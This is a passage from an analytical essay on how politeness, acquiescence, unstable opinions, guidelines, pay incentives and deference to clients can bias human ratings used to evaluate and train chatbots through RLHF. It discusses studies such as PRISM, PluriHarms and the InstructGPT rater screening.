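Nobody seems to have published such a test with a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will treat chatbots socially because the technology is still new and gives stronger social cues than desktop computers did. The argument is reasonable, but it is only an expectation about ratings, and chatbots are quickly losing their novelty.

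People often write politely to chatbots. In a survey of 1,028 people in the United States and Britain, reported in Tom's Guide's *Here's what really happens when you don't say 'thank you' to ChatGPT*, more than 55% said they were consistently polite to AI. They may have overstated their politeness, but records of real conversations also contain plenty of courtesy. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users often say thank you, usually in their last message, and that thanks become more likely over the first four turns. However, typing "thanks" takes little effort, and a user can do it out of habit and still click the thumbs-down icon.

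The experiment in *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* connects courtesy to ratings more directly. People used a chat page that suggested thanking the chatbot for its answer, suggested merely acknowledging the answer, or made no suggestion. When people used the suggested thanks, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They also became more willing to use chatbots often.

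In this experiment, people thanked the chatbot first and then rated it favourably. Thanking it may have improved their opinion of it, because they felt that it must have earned their thanks. Or they may have misreported their opinion to be consistent with what they had just said. The chatbot didn't ask for the rating, so the experiment doesn't test the rule that Reeves and Nass proposed.

### Fluency, persona and memory

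Today's chatbots have many of the features that the 1990s researchers deliberately left out. They converse fluently and call themselves "I", and some have a name and a voice. If social cues cause politeness, these features should increase it.

Some evidence suggests that the cues still work, though it comes from measures other than ratings collected by the chatbot. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a repeat of a 2019 experiment, found that human-sounding language still made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes research in which people used more polite language with an AI and thought it more conscious when they spoke to it than when they typed.

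Stronger cues don't always change what people report. Three experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, tested whether adding features such as pictures and voices to automated interviews increased socially desirable answers. Only one effect was significant, and it was very small. The participants were answering questions about themselves, so they had no reason to spare the interviewer's feelings. These results are a reason not to assume that a friendlier interface must bias ratings.

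The effect of a chatbot's memory on politeness is harder to judge. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that kept no record of the user. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it may behave rather differently in the five-hundredth conversation than in the tenth. Someone who has confided in it for months may find it awkward to criticise, or may fear that it will remember a bad rating. Long use could also make the user blunter, as friends become with each other. Simply switching memory on in an experiment would not easily show which of these happens, because remembering a user's preferences can also raise ratings by improving the answers.

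### From the thumbs icon to the anonymous form

Chatbots don't ask users to click the thumbs icons in a chat window, so a user who dislikes an answer can stay polite by not rating it. Suppose 800 users are satisfied, 200 are not, and a tenth of each group would normally click. The developer receives 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an accurate 80% approval rate. If politeness stops 10 of those 20 dissatisfied users from clicking, approval rises to 89%, even though every rating is honest. No experiment has shown that politeness has this effect, and annoyance may instead make dissatisfied users more likely to click.

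A closing question from the assistant, such as "Did I help you today?", comes closest to the 1999 experiments. It also comes when people tend to say thank you. However, the computer tutor in those experiments had praised itself a dozen times before asking for a rating, which an assistant normally doesn't do. A reply such as "yes, thanks" may also only be meant to end the conversation, so a developer who counts it as approval will overestimate how satisfied people are.

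Users might even answer more honestly if a separate AI interviewer asks the questions. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) studied an AI agent that asks people how a meeting is going. One participant expected to give it a very honest answer because it was "an inanimate being". The agent was asking about the meeting, not about itself, just as an AI interviewer might ask about another company's chatbot. But if the developer gives the interviewer the same name and voice as the chatbot, users may feel that they are criticising the chatbot directly. Users may also be polite to the developer's staff, as the drivers in Bangalore perhaps were to the woman with the new video player. In the robot experiment, participants' average score for having thought about the human behind the machine was 3.3 out of 5.

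Politeness towards a chatbot should be weakest when people rate it on a separate anonymous form, because they are no longer talking to it. The gap between form ratings and in-chat ratings is still a risky measure of politeness. People fill in the form later, when they remember less, and those who fill it in may have stronger opinions than those who click an icon in the chat.

Contractors who compare finished answers are the least likely to be polite to the chatbot. They usually haven't talked to it, the project rather than the chatbot asks them for the rating, and they can't favour one answer without marking down the other. If politeness distorts ratings, it should mainly affect feedback from ordinary users.

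## Agreeing by default, and rating without a settled opinion

Some raters have an opinion of an answer but soften their score out of politeness. Others agree with whatever statement the form presents, and some enter a number without having any opinion of the answer. Raters in these last two groups may not care how they look, but their ratings don't reflect a private judgement either.

The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated this default agreement, or acquiescence, with the California F-scale, a questionnaire in which people agree or disagree with sweeping statements meant to reveal authoritarian attitudes. He wrote a second version that reversed every statement and gave both to the same people. Those who agreed most with the original statements tended to agree with the opposites too. The psychologist Jon Krosnick put the size of the effect at around 10% in a 1999 review, according to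 *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Courtesy, deference or saving effort

One explanation for agreeing by default is courtesy. People treat a survey much like a conversation, where agreeing is friendly, and some have more agreeable personalities than others. Another explanation is that people defer to a researcher who seems to have higher status. If so, people of lower social status should agree by default more often. Some studies found this, but several others did not.

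The third explanation is satisficing. A respondent may look for a reason the statement might be true and stop after finding one, or may agree without thinking because agreeing is conventional.

Under these accounts, courtesy and deference should weaken when a rater fills in an anonymous form, whereas satisficing should increase as the task gets longer and duller.

Researchers usually study acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, by changing the wording of a question. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives a classic example in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. But "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so the difference may come from the word rather than from acquiescence. Comparing answers to a statement and its plain negation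 is a cleaner test.

The political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts used such pairs in an online survey in December 2020. Respondents judged claims about the 2016 American election, and each claim appeared at random in a positive version ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or a negative one (he did not). Without acquiescence, the share of people who accept the positive version should equal the share who reject the negative one. On average, the share accepting the positive version was about 15 percentage points higher, even though the survey had no interviewer whom respondents might want to please.

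### Does education lower it?

Decades of survey research had suggested that educated people acquiesce less, and Hill and Roberts reported the same in 2023. Another team then found a coding error in their data. Fourteen of the 2,055 respondents in one wave had answered "none of the above" when asked about their education. The survey platform, Lucid, recorded this as −3105, which the analysis treated as a real level of education. Without those fourteen people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. Hill and Roberts published a correction.

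The second team suspected that some respondents had invented their degrees. People who lie about themselves to get into paid surveys may also click "true" without reading. In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on Lucid and 3,036 on a better panel, which keeps its own records of members' education. The gap was about 12 points on Lucid, where it again grew with claimed education, and about 5 points on the better panel, where education made no difference.

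The new results therefore don't show that education either raises or lowers acquiescence. They favour satisficing, mixed with some fraud, as the main cause of acquiescence online, because careless answering explains why two web panels would differ so much better than courtesy or deference, which offer no obvious reason.

On Lucid, the suspicious link with education was weaker among people who passed every attention check, but it did not disappear. A "not sure" option did not help, since on the better panel the wording effect seemed strongest when people had that option.

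This matters to developers who recruit expert raters without verifying their qualifications. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers have a postgraduate degree and another 20 falsely claim one. Only 2% of the workers are lying, but they make up 29% of the apparent experts.

### Correcting for acquiescence

Suppose a developer shows a chatbot's answer to a large group of raters. A random half see the statement "This answer is harmless", and 70% agree. The other half see "This answer is harmful", and 45% agree. The first result implies that 70% of raters consider the answer harmless, but the second implies 55%, if everyone who did not agree considers it harmless.

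Let h be the share who really consider the answer harmless, and let a be the number of percentage points that acquiescence adds to agreement with either statement. Then:

h + a = 70

(100 − h) + a = 45

Adding the two lines gives 100 + 2a = 115, so a is 7.5 points and h is 62.5%, the mean of 70% and 55%. The 15-point gap between the two estimates is about as large as the one in the 2020 election survey. With a 5-point gap, as on the better panel, a would be 2.5 points.

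The correction assumes that acquiescence adds the same amount to both statements and that "harmless" and "harmful" are exact opposites. It also treats the raters who agree by default as evenly split between the two views. The same figures would arise if 55% of raters considered the answer harmless, 30% considered it harmful and 15% agreed with anything. The corrected figure of 62.5% includes half of that 15%. If those raters have no opinion, a better summary is that 65% of the raters with a view (55 out of 85) consider the answer harmless. The correction also can't identify which raters agreed by default, so a developer can't use it to repair single ratings.

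### Which rating forms are exposed

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree by default, can bias any form that lets raters say yes to a claim. It makes a model look more dangerous if a safety check asks "Is this response harmful?" and safer if it asks "Is this response safe?" A negative question such as "Wouldn't you agree that this is safe?" is worse, because it isn't always clear what a "yes" means.

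Agree/disagree items are also prone to acquiescence. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants, before they talked to any models, to rate statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Average scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were 86 to 89 out of 100. Acquiescence may have raised these scores, but participants were not simply agreeing with everything, because a statement about the importance of reflecting their values averaged only 54.

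Asking "How helpful was this answer?" with options from "not at all" to "extremely" removes the statement that raters could agree with. A pairwise comparison does too, because neither answer stands for "yes". Raters who want to save effort can still always choose the left-hand answer, but if the form shuffles the positions, this only adds noise. If 15% of raters do this and a model wins 70% of the other raters' votes, its overall share is 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67%, so its lead shrinks but can't reverse. Wording the comparison as "Is answer A better than answer B?" makes it a yes/no question again, so raters can agree by default.

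### Labels that change with the layout

The layout of a form can also change the labels people give. Kern's experiment, discussed earlier, gives the clearest measurements of this effect. The researchers had 917 Americans from Prolific label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three judgements of every tweet in each layout.

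| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%, even though the tweets and definitions stayed the same. When people went through the whole batch twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest they were tired by then. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

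Acquiescence could explain why separate screens produced more labels, since a single question offers a "yes" to agree with and a list of checkboxes doesn't. But people may also think harder about one question at a time, as survey methodologists would expect. Reversing the question would help separate the two explanations. If the screen asked "Is this tweet free of hate speech?", default agreement would lower the share of tweets labelled as hate speech, but careful thought should not.

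The researchers also trained a language model on the labels from each layout. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, even when the test labels came from that same layout. For hate speech, no layout clearly produced better models. Good predictions don't prove that the labels are true, because a model could easily learn a crude rule that raters followed, such as marking every swear word as offensive.

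These experiments used tweets, and chatbot answers are longer and usually milder. There is little reason to think ratings of chatbot answers are immune to the same effects, but the size of the shift could be quite different.

### Having no opinion, or making one up

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared each person's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer almost at random, and Converse concluded that they had no real opinion. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

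Real opinions can also be unstable. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but then give B the higher score, or prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having 10% mortality.

A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, involves a private judgement, but that judgement depends on how the question is worded and when it is asked. Neither is a response bias in itself, since the rater isn't hiding anything. But a rater with no view of their own has little reason to resist a cue about which answer the researcher would like.

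Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems are common in the data used to align chatbots. They expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but less stable ones when judging political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support, where raters may never have considered the question before.

### The same rater, twice

The researchers looked for such ratings in two datasets by finding cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people rated live answers from 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see.

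For the second dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (*PluriHarms*, 2026) had 100 Americans judge 150 prompts. The raters imagined that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, and rated how harmful that would be from 0 to 100. A question about the weather marked the bottom of the scale and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Only PRISM therefore contains ratings of real chatbot answers.

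Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

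The 19.9% and 35.7% figures don't measure how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, so people may have scored the other 71 differently because the answers differed. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are eligible, and was 54.9% in a robustness check with a much larger pool.

The 35.7% figure from PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, raters correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The figure appears to count those cases as inconsistent.

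The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged their prompts equivalent. In these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points between versions, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. The two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group as well as a few erratic individuals. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, both averages were 6.2. Raters seem most sensitive to wording when the subject is technical and hard for them to judge.

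### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent pairs in PRISM to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, then sorted these by hand.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. In one example, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The same person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. They couldn't think of any preference that would explain all three scores.

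They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's question. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

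The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only conflicting ratings. The categories also depend partly on the content. The researchers classified inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about greetings, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases with generic content ended up in that category. They acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

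The slider may also have produced some of the conflicts. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model, and short replies such as "You're welcome" could easily be identical. Someone who saw the same text twice on one screen might score one copy and leave the other slider alone. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, which they attribute to people not moving the slider. One of the greeting's scores is 50, and in another of the 44 cases a reply to a thank-you message received 100 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but if some came from the same screen, they would reflect the form more than the rater's opinions.

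### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The paper's most important claim is that inconsistent ratings lean in one direction. The main evidence comes from PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Across individual raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This analysis measures consistency in a different way. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, using only labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

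inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of the rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied.

The scale's upper limit could produce a false link between this ratio and severity. Suppose a moderate rater rates five prompts on a severe theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five on a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The ratio is 0.27 for both themes. A harsher rater agrees about the order but finds every prompt 30 points worse. Because the scale stops at 100, this rater gives the severe prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio for that theme falls to 0.04. The harsher rater looks far more consistent, although the two are equally reliable.

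On the mild theme the ratio rises instead, to 0.48, because the harsher rater's scores there are as spread out as before while their scores overall are less so. The average over both themes is 0.26, almost the same as the moderate rater's 0.27. Dividing by each rater's own variance therefore protects against the ceiling if mild and severe themes count equally, but not if most of the themes are severe. PluriHarms has scores near both ends of the scale, since Li and colleagues included a few clearly harmful prompts that averaged 92 and a few harmless ones that averaged 6.6. The ceiling may thus explain part of the correlation, and repeating the analysis with only the prompts that score near the middle would show how much.

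A bigger problem is that the ratio can penalise good judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, from innocent questions to requests for help with a crime. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has a higher variance within the theme than one who gives both 95 because they mention self-harm. The "inconsistent" half may therefore include many of the most careful readers, and their lower average may only mean that they recognised the harmless prompts.

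The earlier figure of 18.6% for majority verdicts that flipped without the inconsistent raters is also uncertain, because it may combine two separate results. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the earlier figure.

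Some verdicts would flip whichever raters a developer removed, because opinion on many of these prompts is nearly evenly split. To show that inconsistency matters, a developer should compare the 17 flips with the number that occur after removing a random half of the raters. Without that comparison, the flips are mainly evidence that five raters are too few for a borderline prompt.

### Objections and replies

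One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a better statistical model could account for the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that different kinds of unstable rating need different treatment. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference and worth learning from. A non-attitude, where the rater has no real opinion, contains nothing to learn, so they would exclude it. Their reply is sound in principle, but a developer would first have to tell the two apart, and the researchers admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable opinion can produce identical scores.

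One reply to the objection that existing methods already work well at scale is that averaging can't remove systematic errors. This reply is only as strong as the evidence linking inconsistency to leniency. The effect of wording on the reactor prompts supports it better, because the average itself moved.

Inattention might explain the conflicts. The researchers point out that the conflicts remain among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks. But the remaining 100 answered about 60 questions about themselves and then rated 150 prompts, in a session with a median length of 65 minutes. Someone can pass three checks and still lose focus between them, which probably harms ratings of hard prompts more than easy ones.

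Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to test for consistency would add $250 to the $5,000 budget of a project with 10,000 ratings. They concede that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in commercial data, or whether filtering them out produces better reward models.

### The rater who always gives the approved answer

A consistency test can't detect a bias that stays the same, because it only catches ratings that change when they shouldn't. Suppose a rater privately considers a crude joke harmless and would give it a harm score of 20, but always enters 80 because a responsible person would disapprove. The rater will enter 80 again if the joke comes up a week later, if the prompt is reworded, or if it appears in a different order. The rater also gives similar jokes about 80, and so appears to hold a coherent position.

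This rater passes every test despite a response bias of 60 points. A more candid rater who hesitates between 15 and 35 fails the 15-point rule, although both scores are much closer to what that rater thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. Their example is a rater who consistently misunderstands the criteria, but the same reasoning applies to one who understands them but misreports their opinion.

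Social desirability bias would produce the pattern found in PluriHarms. Raters who want to look responsible should give high harm scores, and if they follow a simple rule about what sounds bad, those scores should be uniform within a theme. The data can't show whether this happened. If it did, a developer who kept only the most consistent raters would be selecting for raters with this bias.

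## Instructions, pay and the knowledge that ratings train a model

A rater who always gives the approved answer may be doing the job as instructed. Developers give paid raters written guidelines, which can require them to mark down an answer they like. Raters also know that someone will check their work, and usually that a model will be trained on it. These conditions can all make a rating differ from the rater's own opinion, which is sometimes appropriate.

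### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) contains one of the more detailed accounts of how a developer recruits raters. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data.

In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might upset people, such as violent, sexual or political material, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers had done the same tasks and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the researchers used a cutoff of 75% agreement to reject candidates but did not apply it strictly.

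Successful candidates received training, detailed instructions for each task and access to a chat room where the researchers answered questions. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers explained the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

Newer accounts are scarce. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information about the raters OpenAI used for GPT-4 or later work.

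Casper and colleagues point out that screening raters for agreement with the researchers selects for certain opinions. If the researchers like cautious answers and turn away candidates who don't, the ratings will favour caution even if every remaining rater is candid.

OpenAI's data give some idea of how strong this effect was. The researchers hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers but did not give them the screening test. Both groups clearly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the screened raters 72.6%, so screening did not produce a more uniform group. These results are only mildly reassuring, because InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that raters with different tastes could still have preferred it.

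By contrast, Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers in its 2022 chatbot work decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, according to Coyne. It chose them for the sophistication of their conversations with the model and did not remove people for disagreeing, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of only 63% for these workers. They may have disagreed because they were free to say what they thought, but harder comparisons or less careful work would also lower agreement.

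Academic researchers often use test questions with known answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025) had people judge whether simulated questions to a chatbot sounded as if a real person had written them. To qualify, they read guidelines with examples and then had to answer all four test questions correctly. Two of the study's authors had developed and checked these questions in a pilot.

Other checks take place after the work is done. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI models for maths tutoring and document writing. They needed an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 completed tasks. After each batch, the researchers used a language model to look for poor work, and the first author reviewed the rest. They discarded work that fell short and barred the workers responsible, about 6% of the total. Such checks are a sensible defence against carelessness and cheating,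 but a worker with an unusual opinion may worry that it will be mistaken for one or the other.

### Whose standard a rating applies

Coyne argues that developers use raters for three purposes and seldom say which. In the "extension" model, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. In the "evidence" model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the "authority" model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

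Suppose a guideline says that answers to medical questions should recommend seeing a doctor. A rater comparing two answers about a paper cut thinks this advice is silly and privately prefers the answer without it, but marks the other as better. If the developer wants raters to apply its policy to new cases, the rating is correct. If the developer wants to know which answer users find more helpful, the rating is misleading. And if the raters are supposed to represent the public, the developer won't learn their opinions by telling them which answer to prefer.

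OpenAI's researchers openly wanted the first of these. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore favour a full answer to a risky request at one stage and a refusal at the next without changing their opinion, and neither rating would show what that opinion was.

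Raters can't apply a standard correctly if they don't know whose it is. Coyne quotes an OpenAI instruction telling raters to make sure that outputs "are helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instruction leaves unclear whether "harmless" means harmless according to company policy, the community or the rater. If raters guess differently, they are answering different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why they often disagree.

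*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements about safety labels by cause. Annotators may do the task incorrectly, for example by marking a safe answer as unsafe because the user's request was dangerous. The policy may also be unclear, or annotators may have different values. The paper's examples come from language models acting as annotators, so they don't show how often people disagree for each reason. Some human raters may also want to look responsible, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in values in the data.

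More specific questions probably give raters less room to display their own caution. OpenAI's researchers first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They asked instead whether the output contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected group, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. They did not test whether the new questions reduced raters' displays of caution.

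Raters can follow a guideline without causing problems, as long as everyone knows they did. Coyne warns about developers who present such ratings as the independent judgement of experts or the public. Responsibility for the model's behaviour can then seem to shift from the company to the raters, who were only applying the company's policy.

### Checks that reward guessing

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard ways to screen raters: by their agreement with one another and by their agreement with experts. Coyne considers both reasonable when raters are supposed to get a fact right or reproduce a designer's view. He thinks they are unsuitable when the developer wants to learn the range of opinion in a population, because people with different opinions ought to disagree.

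High agreement may also mean only that raters are good at guessing what others will say. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, paid labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But a rater can agree with a group's members more often than they agree with one another.

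Suppose each researcher independently makes the group's usual choice 84% of the time. Two researchers then agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of cases. A labeller who ignores their own opinion and always predicts the usual choice would agree with any one researcher 84% of the time, and so would score higher than the researchers on a test of agreement.

Pay can reward raters for guessing what others will choose instead of reporting their own preference. For example, a project might pay a 10-cent bonus whenever a rater's choice matches the majority's. A rater prefers answer A but thinks there is a 65% chance that most of the others will choose B. Marking B earns 6.5 cents on average and marking A earns 3.5, so answering honestly costs the rater 3 cents per item, or $15 over 500 such items.

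In general, with a bonus b and a probability q that the majority chooses the other answer, candour costs

b × q − b × (1 − q) = b × (2q − 1).

The cost of answering honestly also depends on the number of raters. If there are three others and each independently has a 65% chance of choosing B, there is a 72% chance that at least two of them will, and answering honestly costs a rater 4.4 cents on average. With hundreds of others, B is almost certain to win, and answering honestly costs nearly the full 10 cents.

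When raters earn a bonus for agreeing with each other, a shared mistake about other people's opinions can sustain itself. Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer a blunt answer, but all of them expect most others to choose a polite one. If they all vote to earn the bonus, the polite answer gets every vote. They all earn the bonus, their expectation proves correct, and the developer sees perfect agreement on an answer that most raters liked less.

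This bonus is hypothetical, and some payment schemes are designed to reward honest answers instead. A more common incentive is the chance to keep working. With a strict 75% cutoff, a candidate whose honest rankings match the researchers' on 70 of 100 test items would fail, but could pass by correctly guessing the researchers' choice on five more. Hidden test items can extend this pressure to the whole job, because a rater who doesn't know which items are tests has to treat every item as a possible test.

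None of this is a problem if the question is whether a program runs, because the best way to match the known answer is to run the program. But if the question is which of two jokes is funnier, the known answer is somebody's opinion, and a rater with a different sense of humour does better by hiding it. Raters may also do well by being cautious. Casper and colleagues mention that when annotators have to select text that satisfies certain constraints, they can come to prefer answers that are evasive or have little substance.

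### Annotators who ask what the client wants

Interviews with annotators suggest that many try to work out what the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

A potential client wanted a company in Buenos Aires to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and left the categories to the annotators. Several of them worried that they didn't know what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said an analyst who checked quality. A reviewer recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

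At both companies, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior, who might ask the client, instead of settling them among themselves. When the researchers asked people at different companies what quality meant, most said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects.

This deference doesn't always involve hiding an opinion. In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using categories from a client's email. The researchers expected them to find this difficult, but the annotators said it was easy and the answers were obvious. They may well have had no different opinion to hide. However, the company's founder had helped select the interviewees, and many spoke limited English, so some doubts may have gone unmentioned.

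Workers on online platforms can have more at stake. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, 41 of them workers, from a company in Argentina and three platforms operating in Venezuela. The Venezuelan workers earned between $15 and $60 a week. Miceli and Posada put the country's minimum wage at about $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only after they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers who were banned before then lost the money. One worker with diabetes had no other income to pay for her insulin.

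Some instructions threatened workers with bans or loss of pay for inaccurate answers. One document included the sentence "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that judges who gave low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". A worker with an unusual opinion would have to guess whether giving it would be valued or penalized.

A worker who labelled hate speech described this kind of conflict. He said that if he labelled something hateful and the clients disagreed, they would mark his work as wrong. His example was "kick the latinos out", which a Latin American would read differently from the client. If he labels it as the client would, he does what the client pays for, but the label doesn't record what he thinks.

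Some projects need uniform labels. Another worker said her trainers had told her to think like a machine, because a self-driving car might crash into a police car if annotators had labelled police cars as ordinary ones. Differing opinions about what counts as a police car would not help such a project. In the hate speech task, though, uniform labels hide a disagreement that the developer might want to know about.

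Workers also help one another give the expected answer. On social media they share guides in Spanish that translate the instructions, explain the categories and advise on how to avoid a ban. The guides help people who read little English, but workers who follow the same guide will tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging their ratings won't remove.

These studies are better evidence of why annotators defer to clients than of how often they do. Miceli and Posada found many of their interviewees through workers' groups on social media, and neither study compared labels from people under different amounts of pressure. Few of the tasks resembled rating a chatbot. In perhaps the closest one, workers judged a search engine's results and compared them with a competitor's.

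### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually include examples, and people may copy more from them than the developer intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions for testing language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For one dataset about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. On average, about 73% of the examples for a dataset shared one pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions repeated it.

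Some of this repetition is natural, since "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. To see how much came from the samples in the instructions, the researchers had 10 graduate students write questions with and without them. For duration, 68% of the questions contained the dominant pattern with samples and 38% without. For another task, 32% used "What is the name" with samples and 8% without. Only 10 people took part, but the differences are large.

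These people were writing questions, whereas raters judge existing answers. Something similar could still happen if a developer explains "better" with sample comparisons, as OpenAI did in 2019. If the better answer in every sample is also the longer one, raters may start to favour longer answers even though the guidelines never mention length. They might come to believe that longer answers are better, or they might infer from the samples that the checkers want them. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the people who provide feedback for RLHF.

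### Giving up money to train a fair AI

Even without guidelines or checks, people may choose differently if they know that a model will learn from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30%.

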